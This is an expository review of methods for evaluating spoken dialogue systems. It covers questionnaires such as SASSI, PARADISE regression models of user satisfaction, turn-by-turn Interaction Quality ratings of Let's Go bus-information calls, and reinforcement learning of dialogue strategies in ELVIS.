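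Hone and Graham's alternative was SASSI, a questionnaire for which they wrote 50 statements such as "the system is accurate". Users of eight speech systems, including voice dialling, in-car controls, a stereo and telephone banking, rated their agreement on a seven-point scale. Hone and Graham then ran a factor analysis on 214 completed questionnaires to find groups of statements whose answers rose and fell together, on the assumption that each group reflects one underlying attitude. They dropped statements that did not apply to every system or did not fit clearly into one group, which left 34 statements in six groups.

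| Factor | Example statement | Share of variation in answers | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| System response accuracy | The system makes few errors | 16.5% | 0.90 |
| Likeability | I enjoyed using the system | 14.0% | 0.91 |
| Cognitive demand | I felt tense using the system | 11.6% | 0.88 |
| Annoyance | The interaction with the system is boring | 8.8% | 0.77 |
| Habitability | I always knew what to say to the system | 7.5% | 0.75 |
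| Speed | The system responds too slowly | 6.3% | 0.69 |

Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) is close to 1 when people answer all the statements in a group consistently. Widely used scales generally need at least 0.80, which only the first three groups reach. Habitability is how well the user's idea of the system matches how it actually works.

The six SASSI factors are good evidence that a single total loses information. They don't show that the attitudes are independent, because Hone and Graham used a Varimax rotation, which produces uncorrelated factors by design. People may well like accurate systems more, for example. Hone and Graham also had no evidence yet that SASSI scores predict whether people keep using a system. They suggested collecting such evidence and using it to weight the factors instead of adding them up.

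That work stalled. Hone (2014), in *Usability measurement for speech systems*, wrote that SASSI had gone through only the first stage of its development, and called for collaborators to collect at least 300 more questionnaires and compare the scores with sales and usage. Larsen (2003), in *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, had found that researchers mostly improvised such questionnaires and rarely validated them, even in PARADISE. The criticism of the PARADISE questionnaire is therefore justified, but nobody had finished a replacement.

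One way around the problem is to ask a single question about the system's overall quality, as Engelbrecht and Möller did in the experiments described below, so that there are no answers to add up. But people interpret the wording of any one question differently, which is why Hone and Graham recommend asking several questions about each attitude.

### When a person does the listening

Hajdinjak and Mihelič suspected that speech recognition was distorting the formulas. If callers mainly complain that the system misheard them, an experimenter may learn very little about what they think of the dialogue manager. Hajdinjak and Mihelič therefore ran two Wizard-of-Oz experiments with a telephone weather service, in which a hidden person interpreted what callers said. This person also chose the replies in the first experiment, which had 76 users, while a new dialogue manager chose them in the second,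 which had 68.

They tried 25 possible predictors of the total satisfaction score. For the first experiment, the method kept two:

Satisfaction = −0.69 × N("no data" replies) − 0.16 × N(suggestions of other data)

A "no data" reply told the user that the service did not have the forecast they wanted, and a suggestion directed them to data it did have. For the second experiment, the method kept three predictors:

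Satisfaction = −0.30 × N(share of checking moves) − 0.23 × N(time per task) + 0.18 × N(κ)

In a checking move, the system checks something from earlier in the conversation. The two formulas have no predictor in common, even though the service, the questionnaire and the type of task were the same. With all observations included, the first formula accounts for 44% of the variation in satisfaction and the second for 18%. Hajdinjak and Mihelič removed about 10% of the observations as outliers, which raised the figures to 58% and 26%. Removing outliers is common in regression, but a real service can't remove its unusual callers, so the lower figures better indicate how well the formulas would work.

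With 25 candidate predictors and about 70 users, some predictors could easily have entered the formulas by chance, and Hajdinjak and Mihelič did not test the formulas on new users. Chance is unlikely to explain the effect of the "no data" replies, though, because in the first experiment they were the most significant predictor of every individual answer that could be modelled reasonably well, including whether the system was easy to understand. Failing to get a forecast shouldn't make the system's voice less clear, so disappointment seems to have affected all the answers. Answers to questions about different things can therefore be correlated without measuring the same thing.

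Hajdinjak and Mihelič also tried predicting only the four answers that they thought reflected the dialogue manager's performance. In the second experiment, this raised R-squared from 26% to 46%. However, they chose these four partly because the answers could be modelled well, so some improvement was inevitable. The two formulas for this smaller score had no predictor in common either.

They conclude that recognition errors hide the effects of other predictors, and that users can judge a dialogue manager reliably only once those errors are gone. With enough calls, a regression can in principle estimate a small effect alongside a large one. But recognition errors could also change what callers pay attention to. Engelbrecht and colleagues cite one of their earlier studies, in which the aspects of a system that determined people's judgements changed with the number of understanding errors. A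 caller who has repeated a city name four times probably doesn't care how the system phrased its summary. If so, a formula fitted to a system that mishears people will be poor at predicting what matters once recognition improves, even if it is fitted to many more calls from the old system.

However, better listening did not make satisfaction easy to predict. The second experiment's figures, 18% and 26%, are among the lowest for any of these formulas.

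### What remains unexplained

Straight-line formulas might be too crude. *Comparing Regression Methods for Dialogue System Evaluation on a Richly Annotated Corpus* (Georgila, 2022) applied newer methods to the 2001 Communicator calls. Georgila trained models on 500 calls and tested them on 506 others, using 16 measures of call length, slots filled and confirmed, and recogniser errors. One of the methods was Gaussian process regression, which can fit curves without a shape specified in advance. The models predicted each of the five questionnaire answers separately. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual answers.

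| Question | Linear regression | Gaussian process | Gaussian process with perceived completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the task easy? | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Was the system easy to understand? | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| User's own expertise | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Did it behave as expected? | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Would you use it again? | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The newer method is clearly better, but its errors are still large. When predicting ratings of how easy the task was, its typical error was 1.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.47 for always guessing 3. For most of the questions, the most helpful input was whether callers thought they had completed the task, but collecting that again requires asking them. Single answers are noisier than a total, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 27% for the original formula. The differences between the rows support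 Hone and Graham, since the same measures predict some answers much better than others.

Probably no formula based on logs can explain all of the remaining variation. Engelbrecht and Möller (2007) point out in *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments* that a single rating contains several kinds of measurement error. After identical calls, one person may give a 4 and another a 3, and nothing in the log would explain the difference.

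Satisfaction also depends on things that are hard to count. Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, in *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, applied the method to library transactions between two people, where speech recognition errors could not play a part. Task success and dialogue costs alone did not predict satisfaction well there either. Adding the number of times the two people talked over each other while discussing something other than the task helped somewhat. Passonneau and colleagues presume that this reflected rapport. In the 2001 Communicator formula, however, talking at the same time as the system went with lower satisfaction, so overlapping speech can be a sign of friendliness in one conversation and of trouble in another.

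### Comparing designs and predicting people

Engelbrecht and Möller argue that a low R-squared matters less than it seems, because people who test systems rarely care about individual ratings and mainly want to know whether one design has a higher average than another. They used two experiments, in which 28 people tried INSPIRE and 40 tried BoRIS, to see whether predicted ratings lead to the same conclusions as real ones. A hidden person typed what the users said, and the researchers inserted errors to imitate speech recognisers of different quality.

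The formulas accounted for 58% of the variation in the INSPIRE ratings and 47% in the BoRIS ratings. When Engelbrecht and Möller predicted each user's ratings with a formula fitted to the other users, these figures fell to 20% and 24%. The average predictions were still useful. For INSPIRE, both real and predicted ratings dropped quickly once recognition accuracy fell below 73%, and for BoRIS this happened below about 80%. The predictions also showed the large fall in ratings when BoRIS used a synthetic voice instead of a recorded one, but they did not reproduce the difference between the two human speakers.

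Engelbrecht and Möller also compared explicit and implicit confirmation, which was the difference between Agents A and B in Turin. It had no significant effect on the real ratings of BoRIS (p = 0.89) or on the predicted ones (p = 0.08 for unseen users), and they count this as agreement. But the predicted difference was bigger than the real one, and in a larger experiment it might have reached significance and led to a false finding.

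Averages survive because errors in individual predictions partly cancel out. With an R-squared of 27%, as in the 2001 Communicator trial, the typical error for one call is 0.85 standard deviations. That trial had about 155 calls per system. If the errors are independent, the error in a system's average is

0.85 / √155 = 0.07 standard deviations

which is small enough to detect a fairly modest difference between systems.

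Averaging reduces prediction errors only if they are independent, and they may not be. If a system has a pleasant voice that the formula doesn't measure, every prediction for that system will be too low, and averaging more calls won't help. Engelbrecht and Möller's test doesn't rule this out. They left out one user at a time, but the other users had tried the same voices and recognition levels, so the formula had already been fitted to ratings of each design. Developers would most like to predict the average rating for a design that nobody has rated, which is harder. A sensible precaution is to collect some ratings of the new design and check the formula against them.

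Predicting one person's rating is harder than predicting an average over many people, because individual differences don't cancel out. A company that used such a formula to find unhappy customers and call them back would miss many of them and call many satisfied ones.

Measures of a whole call also don't show designers which part to fix, so the Bell Labs Communicator team asked untrained raters to judge the system's responses turn by turn, according to *Spoken Dialogue Evaluation for the Bell Labs Communicator System* (2002).

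## Who should rate a conversation, and at what point in it?

At Bell Labs, outsiders rated each response in other people's conversations. In PARADISE, the callers give the ratings themselves, and only once, after the call. Who rates and when they rate are independent choices. Callers can also rate every exchange as it happens, and an outsider can listen to a recording and give the whole call a single score.

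Rating each exchange has uses that rating the whole call doesn't. Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011) point out in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction* that if a system could detect when a call was going wrong, it could change its strategy or transfer the caller to a human operator. Designers could also look for the exchanges where scores tend to fall and rewrite the prompts used there.

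Callers know best how satisfied they are, but people who use a real service won't rate every exchange. *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) explains that they would have to press a button or say a number each time. This would disrupt the conversation and make the call longer and more expensive, when most callers just want a quick answer. Some might never call again. Researchers can give people an easier way to enter ratings in a laboratory, but the experimenter then sets the tasks. They therefore have to choose between collecting users' own ratings in a laboratory and having other people rate real calls.

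### Rules for the raters

Schmitt and colleagues had outside raters score conversations using a measure called Interaction Quality. After each exchange, a rater scores the conversation up to that point from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The calls came from Let's Go, a Carnegie Mellon University system that gives bus times to people in Pittsburgh. Three advanced students of computer science and engineering each rated 200 calls from 2006, with 4,885 exchanges in total. Researchers in this field call such raters experts, but the raters only need some experience with dialogue systems.

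The measure isn't called user satisfaction because, strictly speaking, only users can say how satisfied they are. Schmitt and colleagues also saw an advantage in using outside raters, whom they expected to judge only how the conversation went. A caller's rating may depend on the system's voice, the surroundings or a general dislike of talking to machines.

In earlier studies of this kind, different raters' scores were hardly related, so Schmitt and colleagues wrote 16 guidelines. They asked raters to try to see the call from the user's point of view. Every call starts at 5, since nothing has gone wrong yet, and the score normally changes by at most one point from one exchange to the next. It can fall by two if the caller suddenly gets very angry, or straight to 1 if the call collapses, for example because a frustrated caller hangs up. It can rise by two if callers realise that they caused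 the trouble and successfully change their approach.

Under other guidelines, raters should raise the score slowly after a long bad stretch, although they can give a poor call a higher score at the end if it produces a reasonable result. They judge each new query independently, but its first score must equal the last score of the previous query.

These guidelines make the scores more consistent by building in assumptions about how satisfaction works. But a caller who dislikes machines may start below 5, and a caller who finally gets the right bus may forgive everything at once. Schmitt and colleagues defend the starting score by arguing that no statistical model could predict a caller's initial attitude. That is a good practical reason, but the score then leaves out some of what the caller feels.

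### One call, exchange by exchange

Ultes and Minker (2014) print a rated call from this collection in *Interaction Quality Estimation in Spoken Dialogue Systems Using Hybrid-HMMs*. The call has 23 exchanges, some of which contain only a system announcement.

| Exchanges | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The system greets the caller, explains how to get help and asks what it can do. The recogniser turns the caller's long answer into a jumble of street names and bus numbers. | 5 |
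| 4–7 | The system asks twice whether the caller is leaving from Oakland, gets a yes, and asks for the destination. | 4 |
| 8–9 | The caller confirms Fifth Avenue as the destination. | 5 |
| 10–11 | The system asks for the day and the time. | 4 |
| 12–14 | The caller confirms 11 a.m., and the system looks up the trip. | 5 |
| 15 | The system reports that Oakland and Fifth Avenue are the same stop and asks for a different one. | 3 |
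| 16 | The system offers only a new query or a goodbye. The caller names a bus. | 2 |
| 17–23 | The system keeps repeating these two options until the caller says goodbye. | 1 |

The call seems to be going well for 14 exchanges. The caller has confirmed both stops and the time, so the score is back at 5 just before the search fails. The scores for each exchange show that the call went wrong when the search failed, whereas a rating for the whole call would show only that it was bad. So a designer should probably let callers change a stop without having to ask for a new query.

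### How far the raters agreed

The three raters often gave different scores to the same exchange. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.31, and all three scores differed for 21% of the exchanges. But the raters put the exchanges in a fairly similar order from worst to best, with a rank correlation (Spearman's rho) of 0.72. Rho is 1 when two raters' orders are identical, even if they never give the same score.

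The two results are compatible because raters can notice the same problems but differ in strictness or timing. One of the three raters gave a score of 1 to about 440 exchanges, while the others each gave it to about 1,000. Ultes and Minker also point out that two raters reacting to the same problem disagree if one lowers the score an exchange earlier than the other. Weighted kappa, which counts a one-point difference as less serious than a four-point one, is 0.54 for the same ratings.

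The three raters gave three different scores on a fifth of the exchanges, so a majority vote would not always produce a winner. Schmitt and colleagues therefore considered the rounded mean and the median, which is the middle score of the three. They chose the median, calling it the most objective measure, because individual raters matched it 70% of the time and the mean only 61% of the time. However, this comparison favours the median because the median of three scores is always a score that at least one rater gave, whereas scores of 5, 5 and 3 have a rounded mean of 4, which nobody chose. The mean does slightly better on rank correlation, 0.88 to 0.87, so the median is a sensible choice but not clearly a more objective one.

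### Estimating the score during a call

No one can have three students listen to every call as it happens, so Schmitt and colleagues trained a model to estimate the median score from the system's own records. They gave it about 50 measures of each exchange, covering three spans of time:

- The exchange itself, such as how confident the recogniser was, whether the caller interrupted, and whether the system was repeating a question
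- A window of the last three exchanges, such as how many times the recogniser rejected what the caller said
- The whole call so far, such as the total number of rejections, the average confidence and the time since the call began

The window matters because three rejections in a row mean something different from three rejections spread over 30 exchanges.

The model was a support vector machine, which learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundaries between classes. Schmitt and colleagues measured its recall, the share of exchanges with a given score that it labelled correctly, and averaged this across the five scores. Giving each score equal weight prevents a model from doing well by recognising only the 5s, which are the most common. Random guessing would give an average recall of 20%.

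| Median score from raters | Exchanges | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 833 | 86.5% |
| 4 | 719 | 64.5% |
| 3 | 445 | 51.9% |
| 2 | 218 | 40.8% |
| 1 | 264 | 64.0% |

The last column averages 61.6%. Most errors are small, and 90% of all estimates are within one point of the raters' median.

Whether that is good enough depends on how a system would use the estimates. If it called in a human operator whenever the estimate was 1 or 2, then according to the full table of results it would catch 318 of the 482 exchanges that raters had scored that low, or about two-thirds. Of its 430 alarms, 112 would be false, although raters had given 68 of those exchanges a 3, which still meant the call was not going well. Schmitt and colleagues advised against using the model in a live system until it was more precise about low scores.

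### What the estimate depends on

The predictions seemed to depend almost entirely on measures from the speech recogniser. On their own, these gave an average recall of 60.5%, compared with 42.9% for measures from the dialogue manager and 25.0% for those from the language-understanding component. Adding a human listener's labels for the caller's anger made almost no difference. Callers were very angry in only 5% of their turns, so anger could not have helped much with the rest.

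But some of the recogniser measures also reflect how long the call has lasted. One of the most informative, the number of successful recognitions so far, goes up in good and bad calls alike. Scores start at 5 and can only stay there or fall, so a late exchange is more likely to have a low score. The only general patterns in *Interaction quality*, Ultes and Minker's review of later work on the measure, are that low scores go with long calls and repeated prompts, and high scores with early exchanges, few repeated prompts and confident recognition.

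This also explains a strange result from the linear regression that Schmitt and colleagues fitted to the same scores for comparison with PARADISE, in which more successful recognitions went with lower quality. The regression also gave a large positive weight to the number of system turns and a large negative one to the number of user turns. Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the relation was not linear. A simpler explanation is that all these counts rise together as a call goes on, which makes their regression weights unreliable, as happened with utterances and repairs for the 16 invented callers. The support vector machine did predict the scores better than the regression, though, with an average recall of 62.5% against 45.5%.

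Later results also make the recogniser look less important. In *Analysis of an Extended Interaction Quality Corpus*, Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same 2006 calls with slightly different measures. Average recall was 45.8% with the recogniser measures alone, 47.7% with the dialogue-manager measures, and 51.2% with all the automatic measures together.

Ultes and colleagues also had three new raters score 201 calls from 2007, after Let's Go had been improved. The new raters agreed with each other about as well as the original ones had, which suggests that the guidelines work for other people too. But a model trained on one year's calls and tested on the other's had an average recall of only 33% or 39%, depending on which year was used for training. The system, the raters and the mix of scores had all changed, so the drop could have several causes.

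The way the researchers tested their models is probably another cause. When the training and test data came from the same year, they assigned individual exchanges at random to one or the other, so the model could train on the exchanges just before and after the one it had to score. Because the guidelines keep neighbouring scores close together, this is much easier than scoring a new call. The same-year results therefore probably overstate how well the model would work in practice.

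Ultes and Minker show that knowing the score of one exchange helps a model predict the next. When they gave a model the raters' score for the previous exchange, its average recall was 82%. A live system doesn't have that score, and when the model used its own estimate instead, recall fell to 43% because one mistake led to the next. A method that combines the usual estimate with the probability of moving from one score to another worked better, raising their best model's average recall from 59.6% to 60.8%. Setting these probabilities by hand, so that the score could move only one point at a time, worked just as well. Ultes and Minker accept that the improvement may simply reflect the rating guidelines.

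### Comparing outside raters with callers

Interaction Quality is a useful substitute for user satisfaction only if callers would give scores similar to those of outside raters. To test this, Schmitt and his colleagues had 38 people make 128 calls to Let's Go in a laboratory and rate each of the 2,897 exchanges from 1 to 5. Outside raters then scored the same exchanges.

Ultes and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.66 between the two sets of scores and a weighted kappa of 0.5. The correlation is not far below the 0.72 between the original three raters, so outsiders agree with callers almost as well as with each other. The comparison is rough because the calls were different. The rule that every call starts at 5 also raises both figures, since the raters are bound to agree at the beginning.

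Ultes and colleagues generally recommend using expert ratings instead of user ratings, because they consider the two similar enough for most purposes and expert ratings are cheaper and easier to collect. But one of their experiments seems to contradict this advice. They trained some models on experts' scores and others on callers' scores, then tested how well each predicted the callers' scores.

| Learning method | Average recall, trained on callers | Average recall, trained on experts | Rank correlation, trained on callers | Rank correlation, trained on experts |
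|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (cubic) | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Support vector machine (radial) | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Naive Bayes (kernel) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Rule induction | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

With every method, the models trained on expert scores are worse at predicting a caller's exact score. Recall drops most, from 0.50 to 0.34, for rule induction, which learns a list of if-then rules. Ultes and colleagues also tried to convert expert scores into callers' scores, using how often each pair occurred together, but recall was still no higher than 0.35.

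However, for four of the five methods, the models trained on expert scores correlate slightly better with callers' scores, meaning they come closer to ranking the exchanges in the order that callers did. This could be because experts and callers use the scale differently. If experts always gave one point less than callers, a model trained on the experts' scores could rank every exchange correctly and still get every score wrong. Expert scores may also be easier to learn from because they are more consistent.

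The figure of 0.50 is probably also too high, because these models too were trained and tested on exchanges from the same calls. A model trained on callers' scores could therefore learn how a particular caller was rating a particular call, while one trained on experts' scores could not. Rule induction is especially good at learning such call-specific patterns. In the review by Ultes and Minker, it needed an average of 311 rules to estimate Interaction Quality, and 289 of these covered fewer than 30 exchanges each.

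Expert ratings are adequate for finding the point where a call starts to go wrong, or for a system that has to detect trouble and change course. Ultes, Miehle and Minker (2017) later used estimates of Interaction Quality as a reward for training a system, and developers of commercial services have also had outsiders rate single turns. But expert ratings don't show what score callers would give, so a company that wants to report customer satisfaction still has to ask its customers.

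Expert ratings are also a poor measure of anything the raters are supposed to ignore. Users rated the restaurant guide BoRIS lower when it had a synthetic voice. Raters who disregard the voice, as Schmitt and colleagues expected theirs to, would miss that drop.

### Following opinions through a call

Before Interaction Quality, Engelbrecht, Gödde and colleagues asked users themselves to rate every turn. In *Modeling User Satisfaction with Hidden Markov Models* (2009), 25 people talked to a version of BoRIS whose replies a hidden person selected from a script. The conversation stopped after each turn while the participants entered a rating from "bad" to "excellent" on a number pad. The script included typical problems, such as misunderstandings, incomplete information and searches that found no restaurant.

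Because of the script, many people rated the same conversation, but their ratings differed. Engelbrecht and colleagues therefore predicted the distribution of ratings at each turn rather than a single correct rating, for example the shares of users who would choose "fair" and "good".

Their tool was a hidden Markov model, which describes something that changes step by step and that an observer can't see directly. Here the hidden thing is the user's opinion, and the observer sees only events such as misunderstandings. The model needs two sets of probabilities, which the researchers estimate from the rated conversations. One gives the chance of moving from each opinion to each other opinion in a single turn. The other gives the chance of each event when users hold a particular opinion. At every turn, the model updates its prediction:

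P(opinion now) ∝ P(event | opinion now) × Σ P(opinion now | previous opinion) × P(previous opinion)

The sum runs over all the opinions the user could have held on the previous turn, and ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users think a conversation is either good or bad, and that 80% currently think it is good. From one turn to the next, 90% of satisfied users stay satisfied and 30% of dissatisfied users become satisfied. Before looking at what happened in the turn, the model predicts that 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% will be satisfied. Then the system misunderstands something. If this happens in 10% of the turns that users rate as good and 50% of those they rate as bad, the two possibilities get weights of 0.78 × 0.1 = 0.078 and 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.110. The predicted share of satisfied users falls to 0.078 / (0.078 + 0.110) = 41%.

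The best models predicted ratings from misunderstandings, the type of confirmation and task success. Engelbrecht and colleagues tested one of these models on two new conversations, which up to 13 people from their own laboratory had rated. Its prediction of the most common rating at each turn was off by an average of 0.53 points, compared with 0.69 points when using the same overall distribution of ratings for every turn. The model did better than this baseline, but two conversations are too few to show how well it would work in general.

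Users were also fairly forgiving, raising their ratings when a conversation improved, even after earlier errors. This doesn't fit well with the guidelines for Interaction Quality, under which raters should let the score recover slowly after a long bad stretch. Callers in a real hurry might be less forgiving than people in a laboratory. Engelbrecht and colleagues also suspected that users still remembered the errors and would judge the next problem more harshly because of them. They couldn't test this because they had too little data to include more of the conversation's history in the model.

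### Working back from one overall score

Rating every turn takes far more work than rating a whole conversation. Higashinaka, Minami and colleagues (2010) tried to avoid that work in *Modeling User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues from Overall Ratings* by inferring each turn's rating from the overall ones.

The study used two kinds of typed conversations in Japanese. In one, people chatted with a program about which animals they liked. In the other, one person listened attentively to another. An outside annotator gave the conversations overall ratings from 1 to 7 for qualities such as smoothness. For some conversations, the annotator also rated the individual turns, without looking ahead, so that the results could be checked against those ratings.

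Higashinaka and colleagues first labelled each utterance with its dialogue act, such as asking a question, giving a reason or expressing sympathy. They then built a separate hidden Markov model for each overall rating. The model for 7, for example, learned which acts tend to follow each other in conversations the annotator had rated 7. Finally, they joined the seven models, worked out which one was most likely to have produced each turn of a new conversation, and gave the turn that model's rating.

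Good and bad conversations both contain greetings and ordinary questions, which don't indicate quality. The simplest version of the method had to assign these to one of the seven ratings, and it did worse than random guessing. Higashinaka and colleagues therefore added another model for acts that occur in all conversations. A turn that matched this model kept the rating of the turn before it. The table shows how often the best version for smoothness matched the annotator's rating of a turn.

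| Conversations | Random guessing | Learned from overall ratings | Learned from turn ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about animals | 14% | 20% | 28% |
| Attentive listening | 14% | 24% | 44% |

Overall ratings therefore contain a little information about single turns. For the listening conversations, learning from overall ratings reduced the average error from 1.87 points to 1.59, while learning from turn ratings reduced it to 0.80. The task was easier than it would be with real users, because the same annotator had given both kinds of ratings. Turn ratings were hard to predict even when the model learned from other turn ratings, which suggests that dialogue acts alone are a poor guide to quality. When Schmitt and colleagues gave their own model only dialogue acts, its average recall was 27%.

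Hara, Kitaoka and Takeda predicted overall ratings in *Estimation method of user satisfaction using N-gram-based dialog history model*, although Schmitt and colleagues describe the study as another attempt to find ratings for single turns. Participants used a voice-controlled music player on their own computers and rated it afterwards from 1 to 5. The researchers then looked at which short sequences of dialogue acts were typical of each rating. Their data covered 449 people who finished the task and gave a rating, and 69 who did not finish.

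The method was 94.7% accurate at telling whether someone had finished, but only 34.4% accurate when it also had to predict the rating. Always guessing 4 would have been right 29.9% of the time. Among those who finished, the method predicted the rating correctly for 30%, while always guessing 4 would have been right for 35%. Hara and colleagues designed it to treat all the ratings as equally likely, which lowers accuracy when one rating is much more common. Still, if the order of dialogue acts hardly predicts the rating for a whole session, it is unlikely to show which turns were responsible.

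### The last exchange, the worst or the average

To work back from an overall rating, researchers would need to know how people form one. The simplest assumption is that people average their impressions of all the exchanges. Psychologists have also described a recency effect, in which the last part of an experience counts most, and the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end.

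The choice makes a large difference. The 23 scores in the Let's Go call about Oakland average 3.3, which would make it a fair call, but the last score and the lowest score are both 1. The caller heard the same two options again and again and left without a bus time, so 1 seems closer to the rating the caller would have given.

Researchers can't use the scores in that call to work out how people combine their impressions, though, because each Interaction Quality score judges everything up to the current exchange. The last score already covers the whole call, and averaging the scores would count the opening exchanges again in every later score. Researchers would need separate ratings of each exchange on its own, as well as an overall rating from the same person.

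The closest evidence in these studies comes from the forgiving users in Engelbrecht and colleagues' study, whose ratings recovered once a conversation improved. This suggests that recent events count for more than earlier ones. But these users rated during the conversation, with the latest turn fresh in their minds, and might have judged it differently afterwards. Higashinaka and colleagues had both overall and turn ratings for the same 190 conversations, but they didn't report whether the last, worst or average turn rating was closest to the overall rating. Even if they had, the result would have reflected only one annotator's habits.

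Scripted conversations like those of Engelbrecht and colleagues could directly test whether the timing of errors affects satisfaction. Two groups of users could have the same conversation with the same errors, placed near the beginning for one group and near the end for the other, and rate it only after it ended. A PARADISE formula would predict the same satisfaction for both groups because it counts repairs without regard to when they happen. If the second group gave clearly lower ratings, the formula would need to include the timing of errors as well as their number.

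## How did systems learn what to say from one score at the end of a call?

A score for a whole call doesn't show which of the system's moves earned it, so a system that learns from such a score needs a way to divide the credit among its moves.

Researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives numbers called rewards, and learns which actions lead to the highest total. Machine learning that copies correct examples doesn't suit the problem. As Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) explain in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques*, people can label a recorded call as a success or a failure, but nobody can label the best move at each point. A program that copied the recordings would only learn what the old system did most often.

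### Dialogue as a Markov decision process

Walker suggested in 1993 that a dialogue system could learn its moves this way, but had no satisfactory reward to give it. Later in the decade, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert worked out the formal description that most later work used. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), they treat the design of a dialogue system as an optimisation problem and describe a conversation as a Markov decision process. It has five parts:

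- A state is a summary of the conversation so far, such as which details the system has and how confident the recogniser was.
- An action is a move the system can make, such as asking for the date or confirming a city.
- A transition probability is the chance that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. It covers both what callers do and what the recogniser gets wrong.
- A reward is the number the system receives after an action.
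- A policy is the rule that picks an action for every state.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the conversation got there. A state that recorded everything in the call so far would guarantee this, but then hardly any two calls would share a state, and the system could learn little from one call about the next. Designers therefore keep a few features and hope they are the ones that matter.

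The value of an action is the total reward the system can expect if it takes that action and then makes the best choices afterwards. Walker writes it as

U(a, Sᵢ) = R(a, Sᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ × max U(a′, Sⱼ)

U(a, Sᵢ) is the value of action a in state Sᵢ, and R(a, Sᵢ) is the immediate reward. Mᵢⱼ is the probability that the action leads to state Sⱼ, and "max" is the value of the best action a′ available there. Since the value of each state depends on the states that follow it, a score at the end of a call can affect the values of states back to the beginning.

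Suppose a telephone service in Torino gives the time of the next train to any city the caller names. In up to three turns, the system asks where the caller wants to go, may ask the caller to confirm the city, and reads out a train. The final score, using invented numbers, is 10 for the right train without a confirmation, 9 for the right train with one, and 0 for the wrong train. All other rewards are zero.

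The calculation starts with the last choice, when the recogniser has returned a city that is either clear or doubtful.

| Recogniser's result | System's choice | Chance of the right train | Score if right | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Go ahead | 90% | 10 | 9.0 |
| Clear | Confirm | 98% | 9 | 8.8 |
| Doubtful | Go ahead | 50% | 10 | 5.0 |
| Doubtful | Confirm | 80% | 9 | 7.2 |

The system should go ahead when the result is clear and confirm when it is doubtful, so these two states are worth 9.0 and 7.2. Now suppose that "How may I help you?" gives a clear result 40% of the time and "Which city are you going to?" does so 80% of the time. The values of the two opening questions are

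U(open question) = 0 + 0.4 × 9.0 + 0.6 × 7.2 = 7.9

U(direct question) = 0 + 0.8 × 9.0 + 0.2 × 7.2 = 8.6

The opening question now has a value, even though nobody rated it. That value also depends on what the system does next, because an open question is less risky when the system can recover from a misunderstanding. If the system never confirmed anything, the open question would be worth only 6.6 and the direct one 8.2, and the gap between them would be more than twice as wide.

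In a real system a conversation can return to an earlier state, so there is no single last step to start from. The program instead uses value iteration, which begins with rough values and applies the equation repeatedly until they hardly change. The program estimates the transition probabilities by counting. If the system asked the open question 100 times and got 40 clear results, the estimate is 0.4. So the system must first try every option many times, usually by choosing at random.

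### ELVIS learns from 219 calls

Walker tested this on ELVIS, the telephone email system. She had it choose at random in three situations:

- At the start of a call, it used either system initiative or mixed initiative.
- When callers asked for a summary of their messages, it gave the sender and subject of each, gave whichever of the two was more useful at that point, or asked which they wanted.
- When several messages matched a request, it listed them and read out the first, only listed them, or listed them and told the caller what to say to hear one.

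In the training experiment, 73 people made three calls each, 219 in total. In each call they had to find out two things, such as when a meeting was and what number to call. They then filled in a satisfaction questionnaire.

ELVIS needed 13 variables to run, with 110,592 possible combinations. For learning, Walker kept four: whether ELVIS knew the caller's name, which kind of initiative it was using, how far the caller had got with the tasks, and whether the caller wanted to read or summarise messages. This left 18 states. One state offered two options and 12 offered three, so there were 2 × 3¹² = 1,062,882 possible policies. But to avoid confusing callers, ELVIS kept each choice for the rest of the call, so each call used one of 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations. Walker acknowledges that a conventional experiment could perhaps have compared the options.

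The reward was zero until the end of the call. ELVIS then received a performance score from a PARADISE formula, with weights that Walker had estimated from the callers' questionnaires:

Performance = 0.27 × Comp + 0.54 × MRS − 0.09 × BargeIn% + 0.15 × Rejection%

Comp is whether callers thought they had completed the task, and MRS is a score for how well ELVIS recognized their speech. BargeIn% is how often callers interrupted, and Rejection% is how often ELVIS told them it had not understood. All four are measured in standard deviations. The formula accounted for 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and for 38% on average in calls Walker had not used to fit it.

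### A reward for not understanding

The weight on rejections is positive, so a call gets a higher score when ELVIS says "I didn't understand you" more often, though callers probably disliked hearing it. Mixed-initiative calls had a higher rejection rate than system-initiative calls (8% against 4%) and lower satisfaction.

A likely explanation is that the weight describes the effect of rejections when the other measures stay the same. If two systems understand callers equally well, the one that says it didn't understand may annoy them less than the one that acts on a wrong guess. Walker also used rejections to calculate the recognition score, so the two measures overlap, and one weight may partly correct for the other.

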